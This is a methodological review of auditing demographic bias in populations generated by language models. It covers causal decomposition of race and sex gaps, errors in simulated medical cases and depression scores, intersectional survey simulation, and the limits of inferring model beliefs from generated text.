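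Both approaches require overlap, meaning that each group must contain people who resemble members of the other. If a generator gave every Black person a low income and every White person a high one, there would be no Black and White people with similar incomes to compare. Repetitive generators are especially likely to cause this problem. A follow-up study, *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026), reports an average error of 1,076 percentage points in the total gap for one model and prompt, although a gap between two shares can't exceed 100. The error came from a single estimate that weak overlap had made unstable.

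### Gemma 3 27B and marijuana use

Plečko's main example is Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The table follows its marijuana results through the four datasets, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | −3.8 ± 1.8 | +0.2 ± 0.7 | +1.8 ± 1.0 | −1.8 |
| Outcome replaced | −1.8 ± 2.7 | −1.1 ± 1.2 | +3.7 | +0.8 |
| Outcome and intermediate variables replaced | +4.3 ± 2.9 | −0.4 ± 1.8 | +6.7 ± 3.2 | +10.6 |
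| Everything replaced | −1.0 ± 8.3 | +1.0 ± 4.9 | +5.8 ± 8.9 | +5.8 |

The totals are sums of the three effects, and the +3.7 is the real spurious effect plus the published change of +1.9.

In reality, minority adults use marijuana less often than White adults with the same age, sex, education and income. When Gemma generates education, income and marijuana use, this gap, the direct effect, reverses. Plečko concludes that the model encodes a stereotype about minorities. But the reversal is statistically significant in only one of the three generated datasets. When Gemma generates everything, the direct effect could be anywhere from −9.3 to +7.3 points.

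That last interval is as wide as a simple comparison would give if one group had only about a hundred members. Plečko doesn't report how many of the 8,192 people were in each group, so the width could be due to one group being small or to poor overlap between the groups.

The one significant reversal is also less certain than it looks. The study measured 270 generated effects, and if all of them were truly zero, about one would still be this far from zero by chance. The evidence that Gemma's direct effect differs from the real one is much stronger. The difference is 8.1 points (interval about ±3.4), which would remain significant after correcting for 270 comparisons. The safest conclusion is that Gemma does not reproduce the real pattern of lower minority use when a prompt states only race, age and sex. This matters because such prompts are common, even though the result for the fourth dataset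 is inconclusive.

More than half of the 10.6-point gap in the third dataset is spurious. The ages in that dataset come from the survey, so Gemma must relate marijuana use, education or income to age and sex differently from how they are related in the real world. An auditor who saw only the total gap would probably attribute all of it to the race label.

The direct effect rose by 6.1 points when Gemma started to generate education and income, possibly because Gemma's treatment of race depends on education. The direct effect is an average over White people's education, so it can change when the generator changes how many of them are graduates, even if the rule for marijuana use stays the same. Suppose that changing a person's race from White to minority lowers marijuana use by 8 points among graduates and raises it by 4 points among everyone else. If half of White people are graduates, the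 direct effect is −2 points. If the generator makes only 20% of them graduates, it is +1.6 points.

The change in the prompt is another possible explanation for the change in the direct effect. In the second dataset the prompt states education and income, while in the third Gemma generates them in the same story as the marijuana use. The method assumes that Gemma follows the same rule in both cases, but it may not. An auditor could check by putting the education and income from the third dataset in the prompt and having Gemma generate marijuana use again. The people Gemma invented would explain the change if the direct effect stayed near +4.3, and the prompt would explain it if the effect fell back towards −1.8.

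### Qwen 3.5 27B and diabetes

Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B reverses the real diabetes gap. In the survey, minority adults are 3.2 percentage points more likely than White adults to have diabetes, but they are 9.7 points less likely when Qwen generates everything.

The direct effect falls from +5.7 to −1.8 ± 1.6. About three quarters of the fall, 5.6 points, happens when Qwen generates the outcome, so the model doesn't reproduce the real connection between race and diabetes among otherwise similar people. The final negative effect is only just significant.

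The indirect effect changes more, falling from +2.7 to −6.3 ± 1.5, and the evidence for the change is stronger. The effect is still +3.2 when Qwen generates only the diagnosis. It drops to about zero when Qwen also generates education, income, weight and exercise, and becomes strongly negative when Qwen generates race, age and sex as well. A decision test that gave Qwen complete patient profiles would therefore have found a nearly correct indirect effect and missed the largest distortion in this example.

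The spurious effect goes from −5.2 to −1.8, then to −4.8, and finally to −1.6 ± 3.3. By the end, there is no clear sign of the advantage minority adults have from being younger.

### Results for ten models

To summarize all the models, Plečko gives each generated effect one of three labels. It is amplified if it has the same sign as the real effect and is larger, dampened if it has the same sign and is smaller, and reversed if it has the opposite sign. Each model gets 27 labels, one for every combination of three surveys, three generated datasets and three effects:

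| Model | Amplified | Dampened | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 8 | 16 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 10 | 15 | 2 |
| Phi-4 | 6 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 12 | 13 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 4 | 11 | 12 |

The percentages in the published table evidently cover all 27 effects, since they are all multiples of 1/27, although the text describes them as covering only effects that put the minority group or women at a disadvantage. Altogether, the ten models dampened 126 effects, amplified 90 and reversed 54. Larger models weren't consistently closer to reality. For example, Qwen's 27B version reversed 12 effects, while its 9B version reversed two.

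These labels should carry little weight, because they ignore uncertainty. There is no label for an effect that stays about the same, so even a generator that copied the real world perfectly would get a mixture of "amplified" and "dampened" from random error. The problem is worse when the real effect is close to zero. Three of the nine real effects can't be distinguished from zero: the indirect effect on marijuana use and the indirect and spurious effects on salary. They account for nine of each model's 27 labels. In the survey, the indirect effect on marijuana use is +0.2 points. A perfect copy, measured with an error of ±0.7, would be labelled amplified half the time, reversed 29% of the time and dampened 21% of the time.

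A better summary would compare each generated effect with the real one, give an interval for the difference, and count an effect as reversed only if the intervals for the real and generated effects both exclude zero. By that standard, Gemma's direct effect on marijuana use counts as reversed in one dataset. The published label for the change from −3.8 to −1.0 ± 8.3 is "dampened", but the data can't rule out an amplified or reversed effect.

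Plečko also tested whether models from the same developer distort the gaps in similar ways. He measured the distance between two models by adding up the absolute differences between their 27 effects. The two Llama models were 0.39 apart, the two Qwen models 0.62 and the two Gemma models 1.22. The closest pair, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, came from different developers and were 0.35 apart. The average distance within a family was 0.80, compared with an average of 0.76 when he shuffled the family labels 5,000 times (p = 0.62). Models from the same family were therefore not measurably more alike than other models.

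This result is only weak evidence that model families don't matter. Only four developers had two models in the study, so the test depends on four pairs. DeepSeek-R1 32B is also built on a Qwen model. Random error adds to every distance between models. If each effect had an interval of ±2 points, two identical models would typically be about 0.31 apart, almost as far apart as the closest pair. Gemma 3 27B's very wide intervals could be enough to make it look different from its developer's other model. Plečko notes that he can't calculate the test's power.

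### The order of replacement

The size of each step can depend on which mechanism the auditor replaces first. Suppose that the real direct effect is −4 points for everyone. The generator's effect, as before, is −8 points for graduates and +4 for everyone else, and it reduces the share of White graduates from 50% to 20%. Both orders lead from −4 to +1.6, but they divide the change differently:

| Order | Change from the outcome mechanism | Change from the education mechanism |
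|---|---|---|
| Outcome first | +2.0 | +3.6 |
| Education first | +5.6 | 0 |
| Average of both | +3.8 | +1.8 |

Replacing education first changes nothing, because the real direct effect doesn't depend on education. So Gemma's education and income mechanism contributes 6.1 points only in Plečko's order, though the final effects are the same in any order.

Averaging over all possible orders gives Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) uses them to attribute a change in a distribution to separate mechanisms. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) cites the dependence on order as the reason for averaging.

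Plečko chose his order for practical reasons. It lets a program take real people's data and have the language model fill in the rest. The other orders require simulating real-world marijuana use for generated people. That takes a statistical model of how use depends on everything else, which is hard to fit with limited data. The follow-up by Okanović and colleagues fits statistical models to the surveys, including one based on 45,133 respondents to the drug-use survey, so other orders now seem feasible.

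An average can also hide disagreement among the results it combines. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) studied the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a related method that splits a gap into a part explained by the groups' characteristics and an unexplained part. The analyst must choose one group as the reference. They compared deaths among men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of the patients. With linear regression, changing the reference group reversed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets, but the reversal was significant at the 5% level in only two. With TabPFN, a much more flexible prediction model, there were reversals in 76 subsets, and they were significant in 19.

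Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, for instance, the men's characteristics appeared to raise their death rate by 2.1 points when women were the reference group, but to lower it by 0.7 points when men were. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting both results instead of an average.

The direct effect in an audit also depends on this choice. Plečko calculates it for White people and men. In the example where race has opposite effects on graduates and non-graduates, the direct effect is −2 points for White people, half of whom have degrees, and +0.4 points for the minority group, 30% of whom have degrees. An auditor could estimate both effects from the stories already collected.

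### The groups and the diagram

Plečko pools Black and Hispanic people into one group, and the follow-up does the same. A direct effect of +4 points could mean +4 for both, or +10 for one and −2 for the other if they are equally numerous. A stereotype about one of them could disappear in the average or seem to apply to both. Since the prompts state each person's race, splitting the group in the second and third datasets would require no new stories, but it would widen the intervals.

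The data can't confirm everything the diagram assumes. It assumes that no unrecorded variable influences both an intermediate variable and the outcome. State of residence could be such a variable, because marijuana laws and incomes both vary by state. Plečko acknowledges that people have to supply the diagram and leaves removing this requirement to future work. Okanović and colleagues use a language model to propose a diagram, but say that experts may have to correct it.

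Researchers also disagree about whether race and sex can have causal effects in the required sense, since nobody can change a real person's race and keep the rest of their life the same. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023) calls the effects of group membership "possibly ill-defined" and instead examines how a treatment that people can receive contributes to the observed gap between groups. This problem looks easier with generated people, because the auditor can change the word for race or sex in the prompt.

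### Facts in a prompt as causes

Changing a word in a prompt, however, may not isolate the causal effect of the attribute it describes. A prompt that lists an income of under $10,000 has the same ambiguity that Gui and Toubia found in prompts about prices. With D for income and Y for marijuana use, it could be read as a request for P(Y | do(D)), where somebody sets the income, or for P(Y | D), where the income is only observed to be that low. The model may treat the low income as evidence that the person is a student or has been ill, and that could affect the marijuana use it generates.

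Plečko's proof covers part of this. Nothing in the diagram causes the switch between real and generated mechanisms, so setting the switch is equivalent to observing it. For the facts in the prompt, setting and observing are equivalent only if the generator also satisfies the diagram, with no unstated facts connecting the variables. Okanović and colleagues state this condition as an assumption.

The measured effect may also come partly from the prompt's wording. Yang and colleagues applied their paraphrase baseline to an earlier audit of 70 decision scenarios, using two Llama models. They found substantial effects of race, sex and age, but none of the 14 demographic comparisons had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase that changed as much of the text. Plečko's study has no such control, and its single fixed prompt could favour one group.

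An auditor can accept these objections and still use the numbers as a description. The direct effect then measures how much the generator's output differs between people of different races whose recorded facts are the same. That is enough to show that the people Gemma generates differ from real ones, but not that a rule about race inside the model produces the difference.

The model may also infer causes from effects, such as a person's sex from their salary. Plečko names this as a limitation because his framework covers only requests that run from causes to effects. The same problem can arise within a single story if the model generates marijuana use first and then an income to match. His prompts list the causes first, but the model still determines the order within the story.

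The follow-up deals with explicit backward requests, such as one for the sex of a 40-year-old graduate who earns $52,000. Okanović and colleagues treat the answer as a prediction with no causal meaning, since a salary doesn't cause a person's sex. They then measure the gap in the completed records. With a plain prompt, all four of their models had larger errors on the final outcomes when they worked backwards. For Llama 3 8B, the average error in the total gap was 10.3 points when it worked backwards and 4.1 points when it generated everything itself.

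### Newer models

None of Plečko's ten open-weight generators is among the strongest models of late 2026. He writes that the method would work equally well on closed models, but that running it on them at this scale would cost too much. The figures for Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 may therefore not hold for their successors.

Okanović and colleagues included two newer open-weight models, with no sign of steady progress. They added a synthetic population with known effects to the three surveys and measured how far the generated gaps were from the reference gaps. With a plain prompt, the average errors in percentage points were:

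| Model | Intermediate outcomes, such as income | Final outcomes, such as diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.0 | 8.5 |

The newest Gemma did worse than the much older and smaller Llama on both. Each figure comes from one round of generation, so small differences between models may not recur.

The researchers instead use a statistical model fitted to the survey to draw each person's attributes, and the language model only writes the story. This reduced the errors on final outcomes to between 0.5 and 0.7 points. Users can also choose effects to remove before the draw. Removing all three reduced the average gap in final outcomes from 6.6 points to 0.5.

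Some users will want to keep part of a gap. In the synthetic population, women were 9.3 percentage points more likely than men to earn under $50,000, partly because they had less education. When the researchers kept only the effects that run through education, 4.2 points remained. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on what the stories are for, and the user has to decide this before the program can sample anyone.

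## Checking whether plausible individuals add up to a plausible population

Whether a generated population is realistic depends on how often each kind of person appears and on which facts occur together. Someone reading the descriptions one at a time would not object to a nurse who earns $62,000 or a teacher who earns $48,000, however many of each the generator wrote.

### Right shares, wrong combinations

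Suppose that half of a real population are women and half of its people earn over $50,000. Two imaginary generators reproduce both shares exactly, with 100 people each:

| Population | Women, over $50,000 | Women, under | Men, over $50,000 | Men, under | Gap, women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 | −20 points |
| Generator A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Generator B | 5 | 45 | 45 | 5 | −80 points |

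Every person in the table could exist. A marginal distribution gives the shares for a single attribute, and the joint distribution gives the frequencies of combinations of attributes. A gap between groups depends on the joint distribution, so correct marginal distributions are not evidence that the gap is realistic.

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing with a real personality questionnaire and two simple statistical programs. One program drew each answer separately from the human distribution, while the other also imitated the relationships between answers. Both closely matched the distributions of single answers, but the average error in the correlations between personality traits was 0.170 for the first program and 0.040 for the second.

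Populations generated by language models also have this problem. Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026), in *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write health-survey records for 6,220 adults in Colorado and 3,044 in Mississippi. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real survey was 0.000 for sex, 0.010 for age and 0.129 for health insurance. Both models generated far too few uninsured people, and a generator that rarely produces them can't show which groups lack insurance.

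The researchers then raked the records to local census totals for age, race, gender, income and education. If GPT-4.1 had related body mass index (BMI) correctly to those five attributes, its BMI figures should still have been right afterwards. Instead, the divergence for Mississippi rose from 0.008 to 0.048. Real survey records put through the same procedure had a divergence of 0.000. GPT-4.1's original BMI shares were therefore probably right only because errors in the demographics had cancelled errors in how BMI depended on them.

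An auditor can look for these faults in the following order. Each check generally needs more generated people, and a more detailed reference, than the one before it:

| Check | What to compare with the real population |
|---|---|
| Averages | The average or share of each covariate, overall and by group |
| Spread within groups | How much people of the same group differ, including the extremes |
| Relations between covariates | Correlations, and the gaps between groups |
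| Intersections | The same figures for combined groups, such as Black women |

In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) proposed a similar sequence of checks for simulated surveys and found that passing one didn't guarantee passing another. Their first check compares each simulated answer with the real respondent's answer. Generated people have no real counterparts, so an audit has to start with the averages.

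### Medical cases with the wrong patients

If three quarters of the people with a disease are women, the best guess for any one patient is a woman. A generator that makes the best guess every time will produce only female patients.

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, had GPT-4 write patient cases for 18 diagnoses. For each diagnosis, they ran ten prompts 100 times each and compared the race and gender of the resulting 1,000 patients with published American figures. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, 966 patients were Black, 835 were women and 810 were Black women. Where the text stated a gender, at least 96% of the patients with rheumatoid arthritis or multiple sclerosis were women. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which are about equally common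 in both sexes, GPT-4 wrote too many men. Hispanic and Asian patients were generally too rare, except in stereotyped conditions such as hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where they were too common.

The separate excesses of Black people and of women are enough to explain the 810 Black women. If race and gender were unrelated in these cases, shares of 96.6% and 83.5% would produce about 807. With those shares, the overlap had to be between 801 and 835, so we can learn very little about intersections from a population this concentrated.

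Zack and colleagues also tried two instructions to reduce the bias. Telling GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group made little difference. Telling it to avoid bias produced too many women and Black patients for every disease, whatever the real figures were. The researchers doubted that a clinician who saw only individual cases would notice the bias.

Later models had the same problem. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, 901 of the 1,000 heart failure patients GPT-4 generated were men, although men are about half of real patients. GPT-4o overrepresented men in 73% of the conditions, compared with 93% for GPT-4.

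*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original experiment with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason before they answer. For the median diagnosis, the Black share was 44 percentage points too high with o3-mini and 31 with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 in GPT-4's published results. The wording varied between cases, and fewer than 0.1% of pairs were near-duplicates. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned which groups a disease is "more prevalent in" but gave no rates, which fits the best-guess explanation. Both models are now well behind the strongest ones, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

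### Depression scores for 120 kinds of patient

None of those studies formally tested whether the individual patients made sense. Keough (2026) did so in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* and then compared the same patients with a real population. He used the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that rates each of eight depression symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 24. The usual threshold for moderate depression is 10.

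Four inexpensive models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and GLM-4.7, received descriptions of 120 kinds of patient, one for each combination of five racial groups, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses. Each description was written both as a clinician's intake notes and as a first-person account. Each model answered each version 30 times, giving 28,800 sets of scores. The models returned only numbers, but the design otherwise matches an audit that fixes the group and leaves a covariate unspecified.

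For the case-level check, Keough used a rule from the American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, that depression requires either low mood or loss of interest. A patient broke the rule by scoring at least 10 in total but below 2 on both of those symptoms. Of the 9,590 patients with a total of at least 10, 257 (2.68%) broke it. To estimate how many would break it by chance, Keough kept each patient's total and redrew the eight scores from the same model's frequencies for that kind of patient. The violation rate was then 10.4%.

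All but one of the models combined symptoms more sensibly than chance would. The exception, GLM-4.7, broke the arithmetical rule used in the check in 6.24% of cases, compared with 6.12% expected by chance. The check covers only this one rule, and no clinicians reviewed the simulated patients.

The averages were much less realistic. Keough compared the cisgender patients with NHANES, a national health survey in which adults averaged about 3 between 2005 and 2018. Every group he could compare scored too high, from 2.8 points too high for high-income patients to 5.5 for low-income patients. About 18.2% of the simulated patients reached the treatment threshold of 10, compared with 7.5% of real adults.

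The size of the excess depends on the comparison. The low-income descriptions also mentioned Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and real low-income adults on Medicaid score higher than other low-income adults. Compared with that group, the excess is 4.2 points instead of 5.5. Using the 2021–2023 survey reduces every excess by about a point, although the smallest is still 1.8. The prompts also described a screening appointment, and people at such appointments tend to score higher than the general public. A comparison with primary care patients roughly halves the overall excess. The simulated scores are still too high, but the published range is probably near the upper end of what the evidence supports.

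If every group's scores were too high by the same amount, the error would cancel when an auditor subtracted one group's average from another's, but not when the auditor compared how many people in each group scored 10 or higher. Adding four points to everyone's score creates the most new cases in whichever group has the most people scoring from 6 to 9.

### Spread within groups

Most real adults have few symptoms, and a small minority have many. In the survey, 77% scored 4 or less, 15% scored from 5 to 9, and about one in 170 scored 20 or more. Among the simulated cisgender patients, 55% scored from 5 to 9, and none of the 14,400 reached 20.

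Keough warns against comparing the variance of these scores with the population's. The models received the same description 30 times, with an instruction to follow the statistical likelihood of symptoms, which encourages them to produce a typical patient each time. A prompt that asked for many different people might have produced some severe cases. But these patients include none, so they can't be used to test a screening tool on severe cases.

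Too little spread in a generated population can exaggerate a gap between groups or hide it. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men in the real population have a degree, and a generator always gives each group its more common value. Every generated woman then has a degree and no generated man does, so a gap of 10 points becomes 100. If the real shares are 70% and 55%, everyone in the generated population has a degree and the 15-point gap disappears.

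Spread also affects standardized gaps, which divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation within groups. If a generator gets both averages right but produces only half the real standard deviation within each group, the standardized gap doubles.

More spread is not always an improvement. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found simulated samples whose answers varied about as much as real ones but had the wrong average or were assigned to the wrong people. Comparing the spread of two groups can also mislead when the scale has a floor, because a group with low scores has little room to vary. In Keough's raw results, scores for low-income patients seemed to vary more from run to run than scores for high-income patients, but when he compared patients with similar average scores, those of the low-income patients varied less.

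### Relations between covariates, and missing gaps

The table shows how the gaps between groups in Keough's study compare with the real ones. All figures are differences in average PHQ-8 scores among cisgender patients:

| Gap | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Low income minus high income | 2.02 | 4.75 |
| Women minus men | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Black minus White | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Hispanic minus White | 0.24 | −0.03 |
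| Asian minus White | −0.76 | −1.07 |

The models roughly preserved the gap between women and men, more than doubled the income gap and did not reproduce two of the three racial gaps. The mention of Medicaid explains part of the extra income gap. Accounting for it raises the real figure to about 3.3, still well below the models' 4.75. The models exaggerated the remaining racial gap, between Asian and White patients, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

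In reality, the two missing racial gaps are only about a third and a quarter of a point on a 24-point scale. Leaving them out barely changes any one simulated patient, but it would ruin a study of racial disparities. As Keough points out, a researcher who looked for disparities among these patients would find none and might conclude that there was nothing to correct.

The average of −0.13 combines gaps in opposite directions. Gemini and GLM-4.7 put Black patients 0.39 and 0.56 points below White patients, while DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini put them 0.21 and 0.22 points above. These errors offset each other when Keough pooled the four models, so an auditor should check each generator separately before reporting that there is no gap.

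Even within one model, a gap may be absent because the model never learned that the disparity exists or because its developers trained it to treat groups alike. Asking the model directly for the real average in each group can help distinguish these cases. The near-absence of pay gaps within the occupations that van der Linden and colleagues studied is similarly ambiguous.

Relations that don't involve a protected group are worth checking too. In the simulated patients, depression and anxiety scores correlated at 0.79, above the range of 0.64 to 0.75 that earlier research found for such measures in primary care. The correlation between depression and alcohol scores was almost exactly zero across the four models combined.

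The correlations between individual symptoms also differed from group to group. Keough matched pairs of groups on severity, then measured the distance between their tables of correlations. The distance was 0.14 to 0.21 for groups that differed in race or relationship status, and 0.37 to 0.80 for groups that differed in income. Chance alone would have produced up to 0.19. These comparisons are between simulated groups, so a difference isn't necessarily an error. But a user can't repair the data by subtracting a fixed number of points from each group's scores, because that would leave the correlations unchanged.

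Correlations are harder to estimate than averages, even with real people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scored several samples on how well they reproduced the answers of 263 human respondents, where 1 is a perfect match. A held-out split of the human data scored 0.98 for the distributions of answers but only 0.76 for correlations and 0.48 for demographic patterns. An auditor should therefore check how well a second sample of real people scores before blaming a generator for a low score.

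### Intersections of groups

The first obstacle to checking intersectional groups is often a lack of reference data. Van der Linden and colleagues couldn't check the share of Black women in each occupation because the labour statistics they used don't report it. Keough's simulated transgender women scored 2.7 points higher on the PHQ-8 than the cisgender women, and the transgender men scored 3.4 points higher than the cisgender men. He couldn't say whether these gaps were too large because no national dataset released by the US government includes both the PHQ-8 and gender identity.

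Opinion surveys have better data. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) used 15 rounds of a large American panel run by Pew Research Center. They defined groups by up to three of seven attributes (age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education) and calculated how each group with at least 20 respondents had answered. They then asked eight models to distribute 1,000 imaginary members of each group across the possible answers to each question. The main experiment produced 15.7 million simulated answer distributions.

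In the real data, the effects of two attributes roughly add up. If Republicans choose an answer 10 points more often than the average American and Black people choose it 4 points less often, Black Republicans choose it about 6 points more often.

To find out whether the models also combine attributes, the researchers compared patterns of error. Let e_A be the list of differences between the simulated and real shares of each answer for people with attribute A. A model that uses both A and B should make both errors at once, so its error for the pair, e_AB, should point in the same direction as e_A + e_B. If the model ignores B, e_AB should resemble e_A alone. The measure of resemblance is the cosine:

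cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

It is 1 when two patterns point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

A single attribute explained the pair's error better than the sum did in 75% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. This test favours the single attribute, because either of the two can beat the sum. In simulated tests, a single attribute would still have been the better explanation in 40% of cases for a model that combined attributes perfectly, and in 84% for one that always ignored an attribute. The real models were much closer to the second figure. With three attributes, the full sum gave the best explanation in only 8% to 10% of cases. Rennard and Xypolopoulos conclude that models respond to only one or two dimensions of identity at once.

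Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were tested on only part of the data and did no better. Telling two of the older models to use both attributes, or to reason step by step, didn't help either. Judged by the real answers, the models ignored race and religion too often and gender not often enough. Wang and colleagues likewise found the largest errors for religious affiliation and ethnic origin when models answered on behalf of real respondents.

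All this evidence comes from survey answers, so it is uncertain how much of it applies to invented lives. The result held when the models played one person per call, which is closer to how an audit generates people. But the models that produced Keough's depression scores clearly responded to more than two attributes, although race had little influence. Adding up the separate effects of race, gender identity, income and relationship status, with different effects for each model, accounted for about 95% of the variation in average scores. A life story also has room for many more details than a multiple-choice answer.

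An auditor can use four prompts to test whether the effects of race and sex on a generator's output add up. Suppose that the generated people earn $60,000 on average when the prompt states neither race nor sex, women earn $54,000 and Black people earn $55,000. If the two effects add up, Black women should earn about $49,000. If they earn $54,000 instead, adding "Black" to a prompt for a woman doesn't change the average income. An audit of race alone would show a $5,000 gap that disappears when the prompt asks for women. The effects may not add up in real incomes either, so the auditor needs real figures for Black women, rather than the $49,000 estimate, to judge whether the generated incomes are accurate.

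The same opinion study also found too much variation within its simulated groups, which complicates the usual claim that models make members of a group too similar. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues did find that people within a generated group were too alike. The different requests probably explain much of the disagreement, since asking for the answers of 1,000 people encourages a model to vary them, while asking for one person encourages a typical one.

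### Errors that look alike

Error patterns can be similar even for unrelated attributes. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared the error for a pair of attributes, such as Black Republicans, with the error for a randomly chosen attribute from an unrelated dimension, such as age, and found a median cosine of 0.84. An auditor who didn't know this baseline and found a cosine of 0.84 between two groups would probably conclude that the model stereotypes them in the same way.

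The resemblance comes from an error that the model makes about everyone. Suppose that a question has three possible answers and a model puts too many people in the middle, whoever they are. Its errors, in percentage points, might be:

| Group | First answer | Middle answer | Last answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Americans | −10 | +20 | −10 |
| Women | −12 | +20 | −8 |
| Graduates | −8 | +20 | −12 |

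The errors for women and graduates have a cosine of 0.97. Subtracting the error for all Americans leaves the part specific to each group, which is (−2, 0, +2) for women and (+2, 0, −2) for graduates. These are exactly opposite, with a cosine of −1.

When the researchers removed the shared error from their own data, the median fell from 0.84 to 0.28. The shared error also affected their main test, which adds two errors that both include it. Correcting for this reduced GPT-4o mini's result from 78% to 74%, which didn't change the conclusion.

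A further test avoided the problem by measuring how far each attribute moved answers away from the average American's. For real people, adding the shifts from two attributes gave the better explanation in 44% of cases, close to the 49% expected with samples of that size if the shifts added perfectly. For GPT-4o mini, it did so in 9% of cases, compared with the 30% expected under perfect addition.

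A model might make the same error for every group, such as generating only young, educated people who work in technology. The auditor can measure this shared error by generating people without a group label, and should subtract it before comparing the errors for different groups.

### Letting the model write more of each person

A population can also pass every demographic check and still be unrealistic in the details the model adds. For *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, researchers at Columbia University drew 1,000 people for each American state from census data on the joint distribution of age, sex, race and state. They then had a language model write three fuller versions of these people. The first added facts such as income and occupation, the second also added subjective details such as political views and hobbies, and the third was a free-form biography.

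The researchers then had models vote and answer survey questions as these people. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the details and cast the votes, the people described only by census facts produced results closest to those of the 2024 presidential election. The simulated electorate moved left as the model wrote more of each person's description, and with full biographies every state voted Democratic. The same shift appeared for the 2016 and 2020 elections, whose results the model had probably seen in training. The pattern was similar across six models and on 500 questions from real opinion surveys.

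The biographies started from the same census facts, so a check of age, sex, race and state would have found nothing wrong. But the descriptions became more positive as the model added detail. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common, while hardship was absent. The experiment doesn't fully separate the writing from the voting, so some of the shift could also come from how the voting model reacted to cheerful biographies.

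Extra detail can make predictions more accurate when it comes from real people. Chidichimo and colleagues gave nine models information that people had supplied about themselves, including summaries of their self-descriptions and their earlier survey answers. Compared with demographic facts alone, this reduced the error in predicting those people's other answers by about 0.04 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.03 for Claude Opus 5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rose slightly for Mistral Small, though missing answers make that result uncertain. Real details can give a model new information about a person, whereas details the model invents come from its own associations.

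Those associations are part of what an auditor wants to measure, but their effect may depend on how much text the prompt requests. The same generator could produce more cheerful and more left-leaning people in a long biography than in a record with five fields. An auditor should therefore request descriptions of the length that users ask for, and check some covariates beyond demographics, such as illness, debt and political views, against real surveys.

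## Whether the population shows what the model believes or will do

Suppose an audit finds that a generator gives women an average income $6,000 below men's. Somebody could report this as a fact about the text, but also as a sign that the model believes women earn less, that it would offer women less pay, or that women really do earn less. These are four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence:

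| What the claim is about | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Under this prompt, the model writes lower incomes for women | Many independent replies, accurate annotation, more than one wording |
| A distribution stored in the model | The model's own estimate of women's pay is lower | Similar answers from several ways of asking |
| Conduct | The model recommends lower salaries for women | Decisions about people who differ only in sex |
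| The real world | Women earn less | Data on real people |

An audit of generated people directly supports only the claim about the text the model produces. It can't support the claim about the real world, even if that claim is true, because the people and their pay are invented. Plečko and colleagues point to a theorem that causal assumptions can't settle what a policy would do without the correct observed frequencies, so if a model gets those frequencies wrong, there is no guarantee that its predictions about the policy's effects are right. The claims about what distributions the model stores and how it will behave are harder to judge, and researchers have tested both.

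### Asking the model for the figures

The most direct evidence on stored distributions comes from the benchmark with the question about a 16-year-old's marijuana use. Its 169 tasks are built from ten sources of American data on subjects such as income, health, drug use and arrests. The question gives one fact about a person, such as race, in 75 tasks, and two to five facts in the other 94, where the answer is yes or no.

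Plečko and colleagues asked each question in two ways. In the first, they asked it directly and read the probabilities of the answer letters, averaging over different orders of the answers. If the letter for "yes" has a probability of 0.01 and the letter for "no" 0.03, the model's figure for "yes" is 0.01 / 0.04 = 25%. In the second, they asked for the probability itself and offered 22 answers: 0%, 100% and twenty bands of five percentage points each.

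To score a model, they add up its errors over all the answers y and average them over the kinds of people x:

D = Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ |P(y | x) − M(y | x)|

score = 100 × max(0, 1 − D(model) / D(baseline))

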